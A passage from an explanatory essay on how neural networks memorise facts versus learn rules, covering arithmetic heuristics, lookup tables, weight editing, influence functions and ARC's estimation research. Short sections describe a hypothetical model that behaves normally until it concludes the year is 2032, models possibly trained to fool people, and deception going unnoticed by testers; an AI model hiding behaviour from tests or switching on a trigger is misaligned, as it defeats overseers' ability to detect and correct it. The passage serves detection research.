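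The photographs are an easier case than plurals in one respect. The network can distinguish pictures of cars, where the rule doesn't apply, by their content, whereas nothing in the word "child" indicates that its plural is irregular. The coin-toss inputs in the mathematical model do look like the other inputs, but those results are for networks with random input weights.

### How language models do arithmetic

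Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, including Llama 3 8B. They concluded that the models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics", rather than the exact rule for addition or a large number of memorised sums.

The researchers used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with whole numbers and answers up to 1,000. They found by ablation that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model raise the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of those 16 layers were enough for each operation.

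Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one pattern the researchers had defined.

No single pattern is enough to identify the answer, but several together can be. Here is an invented example for 226 − 68 = 158, in which each pattern adds one point to every candidate that fits it:

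| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An addition table with answers up to 1,000 has 501,501 rows, so 3,200 neurons can't have one row each. They cover so many sums because each pattern applies to a large number of them. But the patterns aren't equivalent to the exact rule, and the models make mistakes. When Llama 3 8B got a sum wrong, plenty of neurons usually matched it, but together they gave the right answer slightly too little support.

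When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Other patterns still supported the right answers, which partly explains why accuracy didn't fall further. Silencing neurons from several of the patterns that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more.

The researchers also looked at snapshots of Pythia 6.9B from different points in its training. The heuristics developed gradually and were already the main mechanism in the earliest snapshot they analysed, with no sign of a table that a rule later replaced. But that snapshot came after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the model could have memorised answers before then. All four models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit as people do. Models that read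 each digit separately might use a different method.

### Tables inside a larger procedure

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more orderly arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum. Another set responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95. The estimate can be fairly rough, because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 to any estimate that is off by less than 5. The researchers traced these steps in a substitute network that approximates the model's MLP layers, so their description is also approximate.

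The step that finds the last digit works like a lookup table. A complete table for this step would have 100 rows, one for each pair of digits, while a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 would have 10,000. Children who learn addition at school similarly memorise the sums of single digits and reuse them for longer numbers. The calendar rule also contains a table, since using it requires knowing the length of each month.

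A compact algorithm can therefore contain tables, so finding a table inside a network doesn't show that the network has memorised the whole task. The number of inputs each row is used for is more informative. Each row of the last-digit table is used for 100 of the 10,000 sums, but each row of the birth-date table is used for only one person.

### Removing weights that few examples use

Researchers can also search for memorisation without knowing the rule, by looking at how widely a network uses each part of its weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire split the matrices in a model's MLP layers into components. They ranked the components by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's average error rises when the weights move in a given direction.

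Suppose that disturbing a component used for one memorised passage raises the error by 10 on one text in a million, while disturbing a shared component raises the error by 0.1 on every text. Averaged over all texts, the increase is 0.00001 for the first component and 0.1 for the second. Components with low curvature, meaning that disturbing them barely changes the average error, are therefore a reasonable place to look for memorised material.

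The researchers removed the low-curvature components from two matrices in each of three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Before the edit, the model could exactly recite 99.9 per cent of a set of passages from its training text. Afterwards it could recite 3.4 per cent. For a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

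| Ability | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall, which is surprising because arithmetic follows a rule. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that exact calculation may depend on narrowly used components. The bag of heuristics would fit the second explanation, because each heuristic applies to only some sums.

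The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model's recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, but its recall of each country's largest city hardly changed. The researchers link this to how often the training text mentions each kind of fact. The edit seems to separate weights that the model uses widely from those it uses rarely, which isn't quite the same as separating rules from tables. If a language model had learned the calendar rule but seldom needed it, this edit might damage the rule along with the birth dates.

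There are other reasons for caution. The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit that ignored curvature reduced recitation by about as much. The researchers also needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

They got a clearer result from an image classifier, because they had created the exceptions themselves by giving 10 per cent of the training images random labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent of these images, down from 81.6 per cent, and the true label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned enough to recognise most of these images, but the memorised labels had been overriding that knowledge.

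### Four practical tests

These experiments suggest four tests that researchers can apply to other networks. The table shows what they would expect from a network that had memorised random birth dates and from one that had learned the calendar rule:

| Test | Memorised birth dates | Learned calendar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Try inputs that were not in the training data | No better than chance | Nearly always right |
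| Shuffle the answers and train again | About as hard to learn as before | Much harder to learn |
| Increase the number of examples | Needs more weights | Eventually needs no more weights |
| Remove parts of the network | Loses some people's dates and keeps others | Gets weekdays of all kinds wrong |

Trying new inputs is the simplest test, but a network can fail it even after it has learned much of the rule, as the modular-addition network did before its sudden improvement. A network can also pass with a rule that is slightly wrong. Suppose it has trained on half the dates from 1901 to 2000 and learned that every fourth year is a leap year. It would be right for all the other dates in that century but wrong from 1 March 2100, because 2100 is not a leap year. With language models, the supposedly new inputs may also have appeared in the training text.

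Shuffling the answers shows whether the data contain a pattern that helps the network to learn. Storing the shuffled weekdays would take about 102,500 bits, or some 51,000 weights at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, while a network that had learned the rule might need far fewer. But the test requires training a second network, which is very expensive for a large language model. It also gives little evidence of whether the original network used the pattern, since a network can memorise examples that follow a rule, as the modular-addition network did early in training.

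Researchers can measure how the required capacity grows by finding the smallest network that learns each number of examples, or by comparing the sizes of the weights, as Varma and colleagues did. When there are few examples, memorising them can take less capacity than learning the rule, so a small experiment may be a poor guide to a larger one. Results also vary a lot between training runs. Even if a small network must have used a rule, a large one may have had enough room to store the table.

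Removing components tests the trained network itself, but the results can be hard to interpret. If each fact is spread over many neurons, removing a few may make all the answers slightly less reliable, much as damage to a rule would. If several heuristics support the same answer, removing one may have little effect even though the network normally uses it. Some parts of a network are needed for every answer, whether it comes from a table or a rule. Removing the early layers that combine first names with surnames would make a network get almost every birth date wrong, even if the stored dates were intact in later layers.

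## Which level of detail suits which purpose

Someone who has shown that a network stores birth dates as a table still has to decide how detailed a description to give. A publisher who wants to correct the dates needs a different description from a researcher who wants to know what else the model does with them.

### One wrong date at four levels

Suppose a language model answers questions about the birth dates of 10,000 people, and gives Karl Popper's year of birth as 1906 instead of 1902. Here is what someone could do about this invented error with each of four descriptions:

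| Description | Predict | Change | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | The answer to any question on the list | Nothing inside the model | Which answers are wrong | One run of the model per question |
| Circuit with a closed lookup | Answers to new questions that use the date | The date that later layers receive, for one run | Whether the lookup or a later step caused the error | A separate investigation for each kind of question |
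| Weights that store each date | Which other dates an edit would disturb | The stored date | Whether an edit removed the old date | Unknown, since nobody has managed it for a trained language model |
| Training documents | How the answer would shift without a document | The training text, before training again | Where the error came from | Access to the training text and a calculation for each document |

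In the circuit, "look up the date" is a single component. Researchers know that it takes a name and outputs a vector containing the date, but not how it works. To find the source of the error, they could replace its output for Popper with its output for Bertrand Russell. If the model then gives Russell's date correctly, the later steps probably work and the lookup is at fault.

The circuit also covers far more questions than the table, since ten thousand people make nearly 50 million pairs. Someone who knows which dates the component supplies, and has checked that later layers compare dates correctly, can predict which person in any pair the model will call older. The check is essential because GPT-4 could give birth dates almost perfectly and still do little better than chance when it had to compare two of them directly.

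To trace the error to its source, researchers can use influence functions. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this method from statistics to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less, without training the network again. If f is the answer's score, L(z) is the error on document z, and H is a matrix describing how the training error curves around the final weights, the influence of z is

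−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The factor −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the shift in the weights that extra emphasis on z would cause, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer.

For example, a model with one weight learns Popper's year of birth from four documents by minimising the squared error. Three documents give 1902 and one gives 1906, so its answer is the average, 1903. The formula estimates that removing the wrong document would lower the answer by 0.75, to 1902.25, whereas retraining without it would give 1902. The estimate improves when each document is a smaller share of the total, but in a language model H is so large that researchers have to approximate it.

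In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much individual training documents influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a document had a strong influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models which learned to give dates from names couldn't give names from dates. Well-known facts are harder to trace to particular documents. If 500 documents give the same date, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if together they are the model's only source.

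### Leaving the lookup closed

Google DeepMind's team recommends the circuit with a closed lookup, and points out that researchers already treat the first step of a language model this way. In that step, the model looks up a vector for each token in a large matrix. Nobody tries to explain how the matrix produces the vector for "Jordan", but people learn a lot by studying what the vector represents. The team suggests treating the early layers as a similar lookup for whole names.

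It gives two reasons why little should be lost. The known names are few enough to list, unlike all the texts a model might be given. The early layers also barely respond to what comes before the name, so in these prompts they can be doing little besides retrieving facts about the person.

The steps that matter most for safety probably come after the model recalls a fact. If a model used someone's date of birth to get past a bank's security questions, researchers would want to see how it decided to do that. They could follow the decision without knowing which neurons supplied the date. LawrenceC expressed the same hope in commenting on the team's work.

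However, the closed component might contain more than the expected facts. Another reader of the Google DeepMind series suggested that models may remember some facts by way of others, as people do with mnemonics. In base64 encoding, "VA==" stands for the letter T. A person might remember this by thinking of VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. A lookup that worked like this would contain meaningful steps that a researcher would miss by leaving it closed.

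The team acknowledges that it may be hard to verify that researchers have found all the facts a component supplies. It suggests replacing the component's output with only the known facts, then measuring how well the model predicts representative text. Suppose the model's error is 3.0 normally, 4.0 with the component's output replaced by an average, and 3.1 with only the known facts. The component then reduces error by 1.0, of which the known facts account for 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 comes from something nobody has listed.

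This would find anything the component does often. It would probably miss something that affects one text in a billion, since an extra error of 10 on that text would raise the average error by only 0.00000001.

### Too many inputs to list, and some too rare to find

A table of 10,000 people's birth dates is easy to make because the list of names is short. A table listing the oldest person in every possible group of five of those people would have about 8 × 10^17 rows. At a million answers a second, filling it would take more than 26,000 years.

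The usual solution is to test a random sample. If the model gets 5 per cent of these questions wrong, 10,000 randomly chosen questions will usually estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. But sampling fails when the behaviour is rare enough. A behaviour that occurs once in ten billion runs has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a billion runs.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that ARC worries about such small probabilities because they can rise sharply when a model meets inputs unlike those in its tests. In Hilton's example, a model behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. A table of its birth dates made in 2026 could be perfect without showing that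 the model's behaviour would later change.

Hilton suggests that testers could randomise the president's name and other details instead of writing one convincing article from 2032, so that the model would treat a few of the many possible articles as real. They would then need a way to estimate the probability of the bad behaviour from the model's internals, without having to sample one of those articles.

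ARC tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token, such as "tree", being the model's top prediction for the next token. ARC picked tokens that were the top prediction for fewer than one input in 100,000, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

The best method based on internal activity split the vector from each run into two parts, then combined parts from different runs, so a thousand runs provided a million combinations. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs more likely to cause the event and corrects for that bias. If importance sampling makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, it counts that input as a thousandth of a case. In these small models, a good search over inputs was more useful than the limited information about internal activity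 that ARC's method provided.

### Estimates deduced from the weights

ARC's longer-term plan is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, each kind of network has a method for estimating its average output by deduction from the weights, at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The method can use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation isn't much larger than the network.

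Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator has to match this error in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network. ARC requires the same explanation to work for many questions, with the question drawn at random, so that nobody can write the answer into the explanation.

The estimate also has to be mechanistic, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 for all 100 inputs someone tries, out of 2^n possible inputs. A sampling estimate would be 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n unless someone found a structural reason for the other inputs to give 1 too.

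By this rule a complete table is mechanistic, because it leaves nothing unexamined. An incomplete table gives no information about the missing rows.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a probability. ARC describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples and multiply them to get 10^−18. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples.

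The advantage mostly disappears when the data have no structure. If 10,000 birth dates are random, the best estimate of the share in July is 31/365, or 8.5 per cent, and it will typically be wrong by about 0.3 percentage points. Finding the exact share requires going through the list.

The strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used the weights of an MLP with random weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

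The calculation is simple for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another and replaces negative totals with zero. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the total has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron's average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

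In deeper layers, the values depend on one another and no longer follow a normal distribution. The method tracks this with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Starting from the inputs, the method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, with an approximation at each nonlinearity. In a network with n neurons per layer, keeping cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error roughly proportional to 1/n^K.

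Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method needs computation proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers only polynomial nonlinearities and requires ε to be fairly small. They tested the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer and a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. It outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

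These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously tried to make it run fast.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would almost never include even one such event. ARC hopes eventually to use such estimates to train models to avoid dangerous events that never occurred in training.

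A network with random weights contains no birth dates and no calendar rule, so the result provides no direct evidence about either. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the present method would ignore them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record advice during training about which cumulants to track. If every stored date needed its own correction, that advice might be about as long as the table of dates.

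The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet found an adequate estimate even for the trained network with 432 weights in *AlgZoo*. For now it is trying to improve the methods for random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same goal for trained networks "remarkably hard".

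### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make accurate estimates. ARC calls this full, algorithmic understanding, and says almost all other interpretability research aims for partial, human understanding. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, wants to explain as much of a model as it can, concentrating on the crucial parts and leaving many others unexplained.

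An algorithm might estimate how often the birth-date model gives a wrong year, including on questions nobody has tried, but someone would first have to define the questions and the error exactly. A researcher who understood only the later layers couldn't make that estimate. But the researcher, unlike the algorithm, might notice that the model was using dates of birth for a purpose nobody had thought to ask about.

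In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the organisation's plan as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

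David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that an algorithm could tell which facts need explaining. His example is a model that follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, not in the weights, so an explanation of the model should take this as given. The same is true of Popper's date of birth. But if the explanation can take anything as given, it could take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and deception could go unnoticed.

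Trying to explain everything would also waste effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An algorithm that looked for the neatest explanation might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know. Similarly, someone could spend years looking for the key that generated a list of pseudorandom birth dates, when the network had memorised them one by one. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation, and believes that ARC can't explain anything interesting without solving it.

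One reader replied that training already solves a similar problem. A language model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" and may learn something more general about falling objects, without anyone telling it which facts to memorise and which to generalise. A search for explanations that ran alongside training could make the same choices. Matolcsi objected that training only has to find what helps the model perform well, while the search has to explain deception reliably even if that is irrelevant to performance.

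In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC told Matolcsi that the organisation no longer tries to divide its effort between chosen behaviours. It now wants a single explanation of the whole model, roughly as large as the model itself. The estimator would work out any unstructured details by running for longer. Only facts about the outside world would count as given, and the search would favour simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack", over claims like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model.

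The researcher also accepted that some facts, such as the values of a randomly chosen function, have no simpler explanation. Under this plan, the explanation could therefore include random birth dates as they are. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the world in this way, so ARC is willing to learn facts about the world from samples.

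This answers the objection that ARC must choose which behaviours to explain, but only by committing ARC to the more ambitious goal of explaining all of them. ARC hasn't yet tested whether it can separate facts about the world from the model's own calculations. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method in alignment would face this question, because those models learn from real-world data. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to assess the new plan.

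### When the table is enough

A table is a sensible choice only if the set of inputs is closed and small enough to run through the model, such as ten thousand names in one fixed wording. It can't cover every question a user might ask about those people, and a table made with "Karl Popper was born on" may not hold even for "In what year was Karl Popper born?"

Before accepting a lookup table as the explanation, researchers should also try hard to find a shorter one. For birth dates, that means testing the model on people who were not in its training text and looking for rules of thumb. For weekdays, anyone who knows the calendar can find the rule in minutes, so researchers should at least check whether the network uses that rule.

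Finally, the question has to be about the model's outputs for those inputs. A publisher who only wants to know which of the 10,000 dates are wrong can check the table against a reliable reference book. If the publisher also wants the model to work out which of those people were old enough to vote in 1945, a perfect table of dates won't show whether it can.
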